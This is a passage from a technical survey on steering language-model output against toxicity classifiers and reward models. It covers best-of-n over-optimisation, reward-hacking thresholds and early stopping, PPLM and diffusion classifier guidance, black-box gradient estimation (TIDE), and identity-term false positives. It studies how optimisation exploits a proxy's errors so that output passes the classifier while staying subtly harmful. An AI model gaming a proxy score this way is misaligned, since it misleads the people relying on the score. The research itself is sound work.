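In the tied version, the classifier misses the same texts, but harm settles at 1 in 91, or about 1.1%, and never rises. Best-of-n removes the abuse and leaves the other texts in their original proportions. The true KL divergence stays below log(1/0.91), or 0.09 nats, although the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100. The damage from steering depends on which texts get the extreme scores, which a classifier's overall error rate doesn't measure.

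Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny difference in score can separate the two versions. At n = 100, subtle harm makes up 63% of the output whether it beats harmless text by 0.5 or by 0.001. When Bayes' rule is used with an exponent w, the size of the gap matters. Suppose the classifier's probability of "not toxic" is 0.98 for subtle harm, 0.97 for harmless text and 0.10 for abuse. With w = 30, the output is then harmful 1.5% of the time. If harmless text gets only 0.90, that rises to 12.5%.

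### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. They worked with reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer and give it a higher score. Tracking true quality with human raters would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used another reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters.

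The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

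The gold score first rose and then fell as the pressure increased. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the original model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here α determines the initial gain and β determines how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Both values differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak because KL is the square of d. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

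Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then checked it with a new experiment up to n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under stronger optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the steered model larger had less effect on over-optimisation. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering than the smaller one but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

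Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same decline. One reason is that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes still add to the KL divergence. A limit of 5 nats, for example, therefore means different things for different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

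Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the model's proxy score but did not improve its gold score. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would and did not steer the model away from the proxy's mistakes. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

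The experiments used the gold model both to train the proxies and to score the results, so they leave out an important source of error, the difference between what the gold model scores highly and what people want. The equivalent in toxicity steering would be treating the raters' labels as a perfect definition of harm. Gao and colleagues also list GeDi-style steering among the methods they did not test, so their curves may not describe steering that acts on each token.

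### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error alone cannot explain the decline. For the kind of score in the opening example, true quality X plus independent normal error Z, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality at a given score is

E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[score]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is always positive, so a better score still means better quality on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to texts unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and strong optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every text correctly, so a constant error causes no decline.

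Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what other kinds of error do. They assume that true quality has an upper and a lower limit and that the error is independent of quality. What matters then is how often very large errors occur:

- With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score nearly always indicates a good text. Quality keeps rising towards its maximum as n grows.
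- With Laplace errors, which are large more often, quality rises to a plateau below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, a few are enormous. An extreme score then almost always comes from a huge error, which could have happened to any text, so the quality of the winner falls back to the average of the unsteered model.

With heavy-tailed errors, a proxy that correlates more closely with quality delays the decline and makes it milder, but does not prevent it.

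Choosing the best-scoring text can be worse than choosing at random if the classifier's error depends on the text's quality. Suppose the errors are normally distributed but largest for the worst texts. Most bad texts then get bad scores, but the most extreme good scores also go to bad texts, because only their errors are large enough to produce such scores. In one of the simulations where quality fell, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 0.83. Similarly, in the worked example, most of the harmful texts score badly but a few score best of all.

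Gui and colleagues found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare in answers to five public sets of tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The failures occurred only in code generation. However, these sets contain only 32 answers per prompt. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top share δ of the ranking can change the average result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the possible range, where n is the number of answers per prompt. For a fault in the top 0.1% and n = 32, that is about 3%. Such a fault could easily go unnoticed at n = 32 but have a dominant effect on the results at n = 1,000.

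In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model either the mathematics question and the answer or the answer alone. With both, its results were best at n = 64, with no statistically reliable decline afterwards. With the answer alone, they were best at n = 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct choices had dropped by 6 percentage points. The same reward model judged the same answers, so the change of input caused the difference. But the missing question alone does not explain it, because when Gui and colleagues masked the question while keeping its place in the input, results were best at n = 96, again with no statistically reliable decline afterwards. On a set of easier problems, showing the answers alone also produced no reliable decline.

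### How the safe limit depends on training data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the largest KL divergence allowed. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. The average gain over the original model is then at most

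σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on the gain has two parts. First, a policy that moves only K nats away from choosing blindly can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest, so even perfect knowledge of the compared answers gains no more than the best suitable one among them. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, so it cannot be lowered by more than that factor.

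The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM), since a smaller K leaves information in the data unused and a larger K risks over-optimisation. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. Five hundred times as much data therefore allows only about twice the KL divergence, and the predicted gain rises by only 40%. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

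To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held when they weighted all the answers by exp(β × score) instead of using best-of-n, and when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels.

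The experiments strongly support slow growth with M but are weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues measured the highest gold reward but not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so the rule for choosing K still rests mainly on the theory. The theory limits the gain but does not show that quality must fall once K exceeds log(pM). Applying the theory to a toxicity classifier is a further extrapolation, because such a classifier usually learns from labels on single comments instead of comparisons between answers.

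### The hacking threshold

A developer who has a classifier needs to know when to stop increasing the strength of selection. Khalaf and colleagues call the best stopping point the hacking threshold. Their definition covers any method with a strength setting θ, such as n in best-of-n, for which a higher θ raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that every higher setting gives a lower true reward than θ† does, and the threshold is defined as the largest such value. The rest of the paper treats the peak of the true reward as the threshold, although the literal definition does not pick out the peak, because every later point on a steadily falling curve also meets the condition. In the worked example, the peak is at n = 2.

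Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible regimes as the pressure increases:

- Monotonic improvement: the true reward keeps rising.
- Reward hacking: it rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking: it falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline: it falls from the start.

They try to predict the regime from the two ends of the score range. For example, they predict reward hacking if true quality rises with the score among the worst-scoring texts and falls with it among the best-scoring ones. This rule can fail because even at n = 1 the model draws texts from the whole range. Suppose quality rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest-scoring tenth of texts and then falls steadily back to 0. The rule predicts an initial gain, but going from n = 1 to n = 2 already lowers average quality from 0.50 to 0.37.

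### Can the curve turn more than once?

The four regimes rest on a theorem in the same paper, which states that the average true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n and similar methods. The theorem requires only that the true reward is bounded.

A small change to the worked example contradicts the theorem. Let the worst-scoring 9% of texts be openly abusive, the next 89% harmless, the next 1.9% subtly harmful and the top 0.1% harmless again. The probability that best-of-n chooses a harmful text is now

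0.999ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The chance that the chosen text is harmful falls from 10.9% at n = 1 to 4.6% at n = 2, rises to 77% at n = 100 and drops to 37% at n = 1,000. If a harmless text has a true reward of 1 and a harmful one a reward of 0, the average true reward rises, falls and rises again, changing direction twice even though the example meets all the theorem's conditions.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which relies on a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. His result limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution shifts. The function in the proof is the true reward multiplied by a term that depends on θ, so it changes with the distribution and Karlin's result does not apply.

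Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold. Let Q(u) be the average quality of texts at position u in the score ranking. The average quality under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

and V has no more turning points than Q. In the original worked example, going up the ranking leads from abuse to harmless text to subtle harm. Quality rises once and falls once, so the curve for best-of-n can turn only once. In the modified example quality rises again at the very top, which makes a second turn possible. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only if true quality itself has a single peak as the score improves.

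This matters to anyone who increases n until results get worse. A developer who saw harm fall between n = 500 and n = 1,000 in the modified example might conclude that larger values were safe, though n = 2 would have been far better.

### Stopping early

HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak directly. It takes a set of texts with both proxy scores and true rewards, replaces the proxy scores by their ranks u, and writes r(u) for the true reward at each rank. For best-of-n it then solves

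∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with n, so it is zero at the peak. In the original worked example, the solution is n = 2.28, which HedgeTune rounds to 2. In the modified example, the equation has two solutions, one of which, near n = 156, is the point of greatest harm. A numerical solver could return either, so it would be safer to calculate the whole curve first.

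Khalaf and colleagues also apply the algorithm to soft best-of-n, which draws n texts and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 every text has the same chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Tuning λ allows a large n without always taking the top-scoring text.

In one experiment, researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and created a known fault by reversing the ranking among the best-scoring ones. HedgeTune found the number of samples, n, at which the true reward peaked. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more expected reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

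A more realistic experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model supplied the labels for training small proxies, which then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more apparent for proxies trained on less data or on labels with 25% random errors. Where it occurred, an ordinary search over the settings could still find a good value of n, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak without the later decline. With some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was n = 1, which means no steering. In a few runs, the true reward stayed flat or fell at first, then rose at large n.

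HedgeTune needs examples with known true reward, but only once per calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. For toxicity, the obvious source is human raters. But if 1% of outputs are subtly harmful, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. If the sample contains none, HedgeTune would have no basis for stopping, because better scores would never go with more harm in that sample. Raters also have to recognise the subtle harm.

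Gui and colleagues use a simpler rule for cases where quality has a single peak as the score improves. They stop at the first n where one more sample brings no gain. In the worked example, a second sample reduces harm by 7.2 percentage points and a third increases it by 0.2, so the rule gives n = 2. They also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of texts tested. They checked the rule on real answers by choosing a limit on n with half of the data and evaluating it on the other half. Their measure of quality at the top of the ranking reliably predicted where a limit would help, about as well as ordinary rank accuracy did.

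Stopping early limits the harm but doesn't correct the classifier's ranking. In the worked example, total harm is lowest at n = 2, but the share of subtly harmful texts has doubled from 1% to 2%. To do better, a developer has to change the scores or the way the program uses them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and changes how best-of-n uses its scores, with a pessimistic selection rule.

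## What happens when the generator follows the classifier's gradient

Best-of-n makes a text at most n times as likely, so a text with a probability of one in a trillion stays extremely rare even at n = 1,000. Following the classifier's gradient has no such limit, because it changes numbers inside the generator step by step and can move them to values the generator would not otherwise produce.

PPLM adjusts the model's hidden states before each token, and the gradient can lead to states far from any in the training data. Its single-layer classifier takes a weighted sum of these states, averaged over the text, so with two labels the gradient points the same way from every starting point. Suppose the sum lies between −4 and 4 for every training text, which corresponds to scores between 0.02 and 0.98. Following the gradient can push the sum to 10, where the score is 0.99995. The classifier is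 more confident there than on any training text, although the hidden states may not belong to any sensible text.

Inputs like these are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A test set drawn from ordinary comments contains hardly any of them, so a classifier can score well on it and still misclassify them.

### Accurate classifiers with useless gradients

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, repeat a proof that a classifier's gradients can change while its accuracy stays the same. A neural classifier computes a raw output hᵢ(x) for each class i and converts these outputs into probabilities:

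log p(y | x) = h_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

Adding the same function g(x) to every raw output does not affect the probabilities, the training loss or the accuracy, because g appears in both terms on the right and cancels. But the gradient of each raw output changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

The proof is correct but too narrow to support Kawar and colleagues' argument. Guidance normally follows the gradient of log p(y | x), where g also cancels, so g would misdirect only a method that follows the gradient of a raw output.

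Guidance follows the classifier's gradient, which can't be fully checked by testing on real texts. Suppose a classifier has one input, x₁, that measures politeness and another, x₂, that is zero in every real text. Let the log-odds of "not toxic" be x₁ + k × x₂. Every value of k gives the same scores on real texts, so testing on them can't reveal k. But the gradient is (1, k), which does depend on k. With k = 10, 99% of the increase in log-odds from a step along the gradient comes from x₂ and only 1% from politeness.

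Small ripples in the score cause similar problems. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to the log-odds changes them by at most 0.01, so nearly every label stays the same and accuracy on the test examples barely changes. But it changes the slope by up to 10, and guidance depends on the slope, often at points far from any example.

### How PPLM holds the text back

PPLM has two guards against drifting into such regions. The first acts during the updates. Besides the step that raises the classifier's score, the program takes a step that lowers the KL divergence between the changed next-token distribution p̃ and the original one p:

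KL = Σ p̃(token) × log[p̃(token) / p(token)]

The logarithm penalises tokens to which the original model gives almost no probability. If the updates raise a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, that token adds 0.8 nats to the sum. If they raise it from one in a million to 0.5, it adds 6.6 nats.

The second guard acts when the program draws the token. Madotto and colleagues call it post-norm geometric fusion and use it to avoid adversarial generation, in which the output satisfies the classifier without having the attribute. Fusion multiplies the two distributions, each raised to a power:

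p_final(token) ∝ p̃(token)^m × p(token)^(1−m)

Here m, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the steered distribution. Suppose that steering gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.5 and a sensible one 0.3, while the original model gave them 0.000001 and 0.2. Without fusion (m = 1), the nonsensical token is 1.7 times as likely as the sensible one. At m = 0.9 it is about half as likely, and at m = 0.5 about 1/350 as likely. Light fusion can therefore leave nonsensical tokens fairly likely, while heavy fusion also removes much of the steering.

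In *Taming the Beast*, Madotto (2021) tested what happens when the steering is too strong for these safeguards. He varied the step size and the number of updates per token in a chatbot, then measured the replies by their perplexity and with a separate classifier that was not used for steering. With small steps and few updates, the replies stayed positive even when the target was negative. Once both settings passed a certain level, the replies were no longer fluent. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the target sentiment was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones, probably because the training data had given the chatbot a cheerful tone.

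The broken text is easy to recognise. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) prints a PPLM sample about a film, steered towards negative sentiment, that ends in "a, a, a". Madotto also tried weighted decoding, which raises the probabilities of suitable words directly. It increased the chatbot's perplexity from 39.6 to 53.0, while PPLM increased it only to 45.9 and produced the intended attribute more often. He suspects that the KL step and the fusion explain PPLM's advantage, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these two guards.

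Both guards measure how far the output departs from what the language model would have written, so neither can detect a fluent sentence that the classifier scores wrongly.

Another option is to apply the classifier only to likely text. In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) use a classifier to rank only the next tokens that an unchanged language model rates most likely. They then train a short sequence of artificial tokens, placed before the prompt, to make the model more likely to choose the better-ranked candidates. Starting from negative prompts, DisCup produced text that a separate classifier labelled positive 65% of the time, at a perplexity of 48.7, compared with 8.7% for PPLM, at a perplexity of 113.5. Restricting the candidates may have helped, though DisCup also differs from PPLM in its classifier and its training.

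### Image generators as a test case

Image generation offers the clearest evidence on guidance gradients because researchers can control exactly how unfamiliar the classifier's inputs are. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several hundred steps until an image remains. At each step it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Classifier guidance shifts the mean:

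μ′ = μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current noisy image, y is the class the image should show, such as "baseball", and s is the steering strength. The classifier has to classify images that are still mostly noise, and ordinary classifiers aren't trained on such images.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained two copies of the same network to recognise photographs labelled "female" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. One copy learned from clean photographs, and the other, which they call robust, learned from photographs with the diffusion model's noise added. They tested both at every noise level, and the copy trained on clean photographs fell to random guessing before step 100 of the 400 noise steps.

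Its gradients were unstable as well. Vaeth and colleagues took two versions of a photograph at neighbouring noise levels and divided the change in the gradient by the change in the image:

S = ‖∇f(xₜ) − ∇f(xₜ₋₁)‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

A high value means that a tiny change in the picture greatly changes the direction of the guidance. The copy trained on clean photographs had far higher values than the robust one. When Vaeth and colleagues used the clean-trained copy's gradients directly, guidance pushed the process so far off course that it produced no samples.

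They tried two repairs that leave the classifier unchanged. The first gives it a rough preview of the finished image, which the diffusion model can produce at any step by estimating the noise in the current image and subtracting it. With these previews, the classifier's accuracy was high again, and its gradients became much more stable, though still less stable than the robust classifier's. This is direct evidence that a classifier can regain its accuracy without regaining equally good gradients. Using the previews also takes much more memory, because the program has to compute gradients through the diffusion model as well.

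The second repair averages the gradients over time. With g for the newest gradient, the program follows

vₜ = β × vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × g

At β = 0.99, each new gradient has a weight of 1% in the average. Directions that keep flipping cancel out, while those that persist build up. The average starts from zero, so even a constant gradient reaches only 10% of its full strength after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Vaeth and colleagues chose this slow start because the first gradients come from images that contain almost no information. They also tried Adam, a common optimisation rule that rescales each gradient by its recent size, but it amplified the instability.

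The images were judged by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. A class-specific version compares the output only with real images of the target class. On CelebA, previews combined with averaging at β = 0.99 achieved a class-specific FID of 13.9, better than the robust classifier's best result.

The second data set, SportBalls, contains artificial pictures of three kinds of ball, and the target was baseballs. Guidance raised the share of images that the classifier accepted as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and reduced the class-specific distance from 155.2 to 18.5. The ordinary distance, which also reflects variety, rose from 54.4 to 69.6, as expected when a generator stops drawing two of the three balls. On larger portraits, with a diffusion model that other researchers had trained, the classifier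 accepted over 99% of the images, and the class-specific distance fell by 7.5 points.

These acceptance rates come from the guiding classifier, so they show only that guidance produced images the classifier accepts. The class-specific distances are better evidence because they are based on real images. For every guidance method on CelebA, this distance improved with steering strength up to a point and then got worse.

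### Training on misleading images

Kawar and colleagues started with a classifier already trained on noisy images and asked whether its gradients could be improved further. They used adversarial training, in which the program alters each training image slightly to mislead the classifier, then trains it to give the correct answer anyway. They also call the resulting classifier robust, but in a stricter sense than Vaeth and colleagues do. In the earlier two-input example, such training would include texts with x₂ slightly above or below zero. A classifier with k = 10 would get many of these wrong, so training would reduce k.

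Each classifier guided a diffusion model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on noise | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Classifier with adversarial training | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

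Adversarial training improved the FID only slightly, but the FID is a questionable measure here. It relies on an image classifier, and Kawar and colleagues cite a suggestion that guidance may improve the FID by exploiting that classifier instead of making better pictures. They therefore showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same random start. The 5,018 answers showed a real but modest gain, with 40.4% favouring the image guided by the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4% favouring the other image, and the rest expressing no preference.

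Better gradients did not prevent the loss of variety at high strength. When Kawar and colleagues raised the strength s from 0 to 4, recall, a measure of variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.37 with the ordinary classifier and to 0.39 with the adversarially trained one.

### From images to text

As with images, a classifier that guides text generation probably needs training on the kind of input it will receive during generation. An unfinished sentence is like a noisy image in that the classifier has to judge something incomplete. FUDGE trains its classifier on the beginnings of texts, much as image classifiers are trained on noisy images. The lookahead in TRACE is closer to the preview, since it estimates where the text is heading before applying the classifier's weights.

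The stabilising methods are harder to transfer to text. A diffusion model revises one image hundreds of times, which gives a running average plenty of gradients to smooth. PPLM makes only three to ten updates before choosing a token, too few for averaging at β = 0.99 to have much effect. Words also can't be changed gradually as pixels can, so a text method has to apply the gradient to hidden states or other internal numbers, which the language model then turns into words. A small change to those numbers can leave the words the same or produce a different sentence, so we can infer little from the image results about how large a step would be safe in text.

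### When a second classifier checks the first

If steering exploits a classifier's mistakes, a second classifier trained differently should accept fewer of the steered texts than the first does. Two studies report both classifiers' acceptance rates for the same output. One is Madotto's test of PPLM and adapters on six attributes, which used outside sentiment classifiers trained on Amazon product reviews.

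Mireshghallah and colleagues steered 560 short texts towards positive or negative sentiment at each of three lengths. Their method uses no gradients. It starts from a prompt followed by blanks and revises one word at a time. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, proposes each change, and the program accepts or rejects it based on a combined score for fluency and sentiment.

| Output | Guiding classifier | Outside classifier | Gap in points |
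|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered chatbot | 46.5% | 32.9% | 14 |
| Weighted decoding | 50.2% | 34.5% | 16 |
| PPLM | 73.3% | 49.5% | 24 |
| Adapters trained on PPLM replies | 96.5% | 70.0% | 27 |
| Mix and Match, 12 tokens | 94.3% | 65.1% | 29 |
| Mix and Match, 20 tokens | 96.3% | 65.9% | 30 |
| Mix and Match, 50 tokens | 93.8% | 68.6% | 25 |

Part of each gap is not due to steering, since the unsteered chatbot already has a gap of 14 points, partly because it also kept whichever of ten replies the guiding classifier scored highest. The increase from the unsteered chatbot to PPLM is more informative. It is 27 points by the guiding classifier and 17 by the outside classifiers, so about three fifths of the apparent improvement also appears in the outside classifiers' figure.

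The chatbot figures are also inconsistent. Madotto lists the outside scores for five of the six attributes separately. Even if the sixth score were zero, the average would be 36.9% for the unsteered chatbot and 54.4% for PPLM, higher than the 32.9% and 49.5% in his summary. If the separate scores are right, the gap is at most 10 points for the unsteered chatbot and 19 for PPLM. The gap still grows with steering, and human annotators ranked the systems in the same order as both sets of classifiers did.

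Mireshghallah and colleagues also scored PPLM texts with their own two classifiers, neither of which had guided PPLM. At 20 tokens, the classifiers found the intended sentiment in 74.5% and 57.6% of these texts, a gap of 17 points. About half of Mix and Match's 30-point gap may therefore be ordinary disagreement between the classifiers, and the other half a result of optimising against one of them. Garbled text is an unlikely explanation, because human raters found the 20-token Mix and Match texts more fluent than PPLM's. The size of the gap also shows that a search that repeatedly rewrites a text can find a classifier's mistakes without using gradients.

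The gap shrinks when the text resembles the classifier's training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues also used their method to reverse the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the guiding classifier had been trained on reviews from the same site. With sentiment weighted heavily, 97.5% of the edited reviews passed the guiding classifier and 90.0% passed the outside one. For versions written by people, the rates were 83.7% and 85.6%. The prompts in the first test, by contrast, began with phrases such as "the lake" and "the chicken", which lead to sentences quite unlike reviews.

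A third experiment used two proxies for the same goal, and each scored the output much higher when the rewriting was optimised for it. The task was to rewrite sentences so that a character seems more or less in control of events, for example by replacing "wish" with "pursue". When a classifier guided the rewriting, 96.5% of the results passed the classifier and 69.0% passed a check against a list of verbs labelled for this quality. When the verb list guided the rewriting instead, 86.0% passed the list check and only 23.1% passed the classifier.

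### TIDE: a gradient from scores alone

PPLM needs access to the inside of its classifier. A commercial service such as the Perspective API returns only a number, so a program cannot calculate the gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias estimate it by trial. Their method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. With X for all these numbers and Φ(X) for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, each round has five steps:

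1. The program adds random noise to the embeddings in N different ways, and the model writes a continuation for each version.
2. The API scores the continuations, and the program estimates the gradient from the differences.
3. It moves X a fixed distance in the direction that should lower the score.
4. If the cosine similarity between the new and the original embeddings falls below 0.2, it moves X back to that limit.
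5. It stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

The estimate in the second step is

g = (1/N) × Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

where Uᵢ is the random noise and μ its size. A noise pattern that raises toxicity pulls the estimate towards itself, and one that lowers toxicity pushes it away.

With enough samples and a smooth score, this average approaches the gradient of a slightly blurred version of Φ. TIDE uses only 8 or 16 samples. On GPT-2 Large, a twelve-token prompt is represented by 15,360 numbers. If the score varied linearly, an estimate from eight samples would have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient, so the two would be nearly perpendicular. The score also isn't smooth, because it stays constant until a word in the continuation changes and then jumps.

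Saglam and Kalogerias call the direction near-optimal under standard assumptions and suggest that a rough direction is enough in practice. TIDE may instead succeed largely by trying altered prompts until one passes. This is consistent with their tests with 1 to 128 samples, in which more samples did not consistently lower toxicity. Comparing TIDE with random steps under the same stopping rule would help test this explanation.

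The cosine limit is loose, since 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. Stricter limits made the text more fluent but also more toxic. Even so, when Saglam and Kalogerias converted the altered embeddings back into tokens, they always recovered the original prompt. The language model still receives embeddings that no typed prompt could produce, so TIDE exposes it to unfamiliar inputs, while the toxicity scorer receives finished text. In PPLM, the classifier itself scores the altered states.

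The main tests used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each. The model ran at a temperature of 0.1, a setting at which it nearly always picks the most likely token. RAD, one of the rival methods, uses a reward model to reweight candidate tokens, with a steering strength β. DeStein shifts the model's hidden states in a direction learned in advance. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

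| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because TIDE runs until the Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the benchmark then counts scores above 0.5 from the same API. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge this advantage and also rescored the texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. TIDE's average maximum toxicity was still low, at 0.114, so the reduction is not limited to Perspective scores. But its lead over RAD at similar perplexity shrank from 0.053 on the Perspective API to 0.007 on Detoxify. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model from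 Alibaba, TIDE kept a clear lead, with 0.091 against 0.237. Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's comment data, so it may share some of the API's errors.

At a temperature of 1, where the output varies much more, TIDE has to average several continuations to compute each score. With 25 continuations per prompt, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 99.1% to zero on GPT-2 Large, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. TIDE is also slower than RAD, averaging 4.4 seconds per prompt in the low-temperature tests, compared with 0.6 for RAD.

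TIDE stops once the score falls to 0.5, which limits over-optimisation, but a false positive keeps it running. If the model announced a gay film festival and the scorer returned 0.82, as in Jigsaw's example, TIDE would keep altering the prompt until the model wrote something else or the ten rounds ran out.

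## How false positives on identity terms and dialect pass into the generated text

### Groups that abusive comments often name

A classifier that gives a film festival announcement a toxicity score of 0.82 has learned the error from its training comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions of the network gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

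In the test set, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

p(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation gives very different results for other words.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments containing it |
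|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Dixon and colleagues rounded the frequencies, so the last column is only approximate, especially for rare words.

A score of 0.58 would be correct for a classifier whose only input was the word "gay". The classifier errs by giving the word the same weight when the rest of the sentence is friendly. A neural network can learn to use context, but it needs examples of harmless use. At these frequencies, the training set held about 270 harmless comments with "gay" and only about 26 comments of any kind with "transgender". Dixon and colleagues argue that with so little data, nothing in the training pushes the network to distinguish harmless uses from harmful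 ones.

The test for bias used 51 identity terms, each inserted into a set of sentence templates. Some templates are harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others are hateful, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves. The network's false positive rate varied widely from one term to another.

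### A dialect that raters misread

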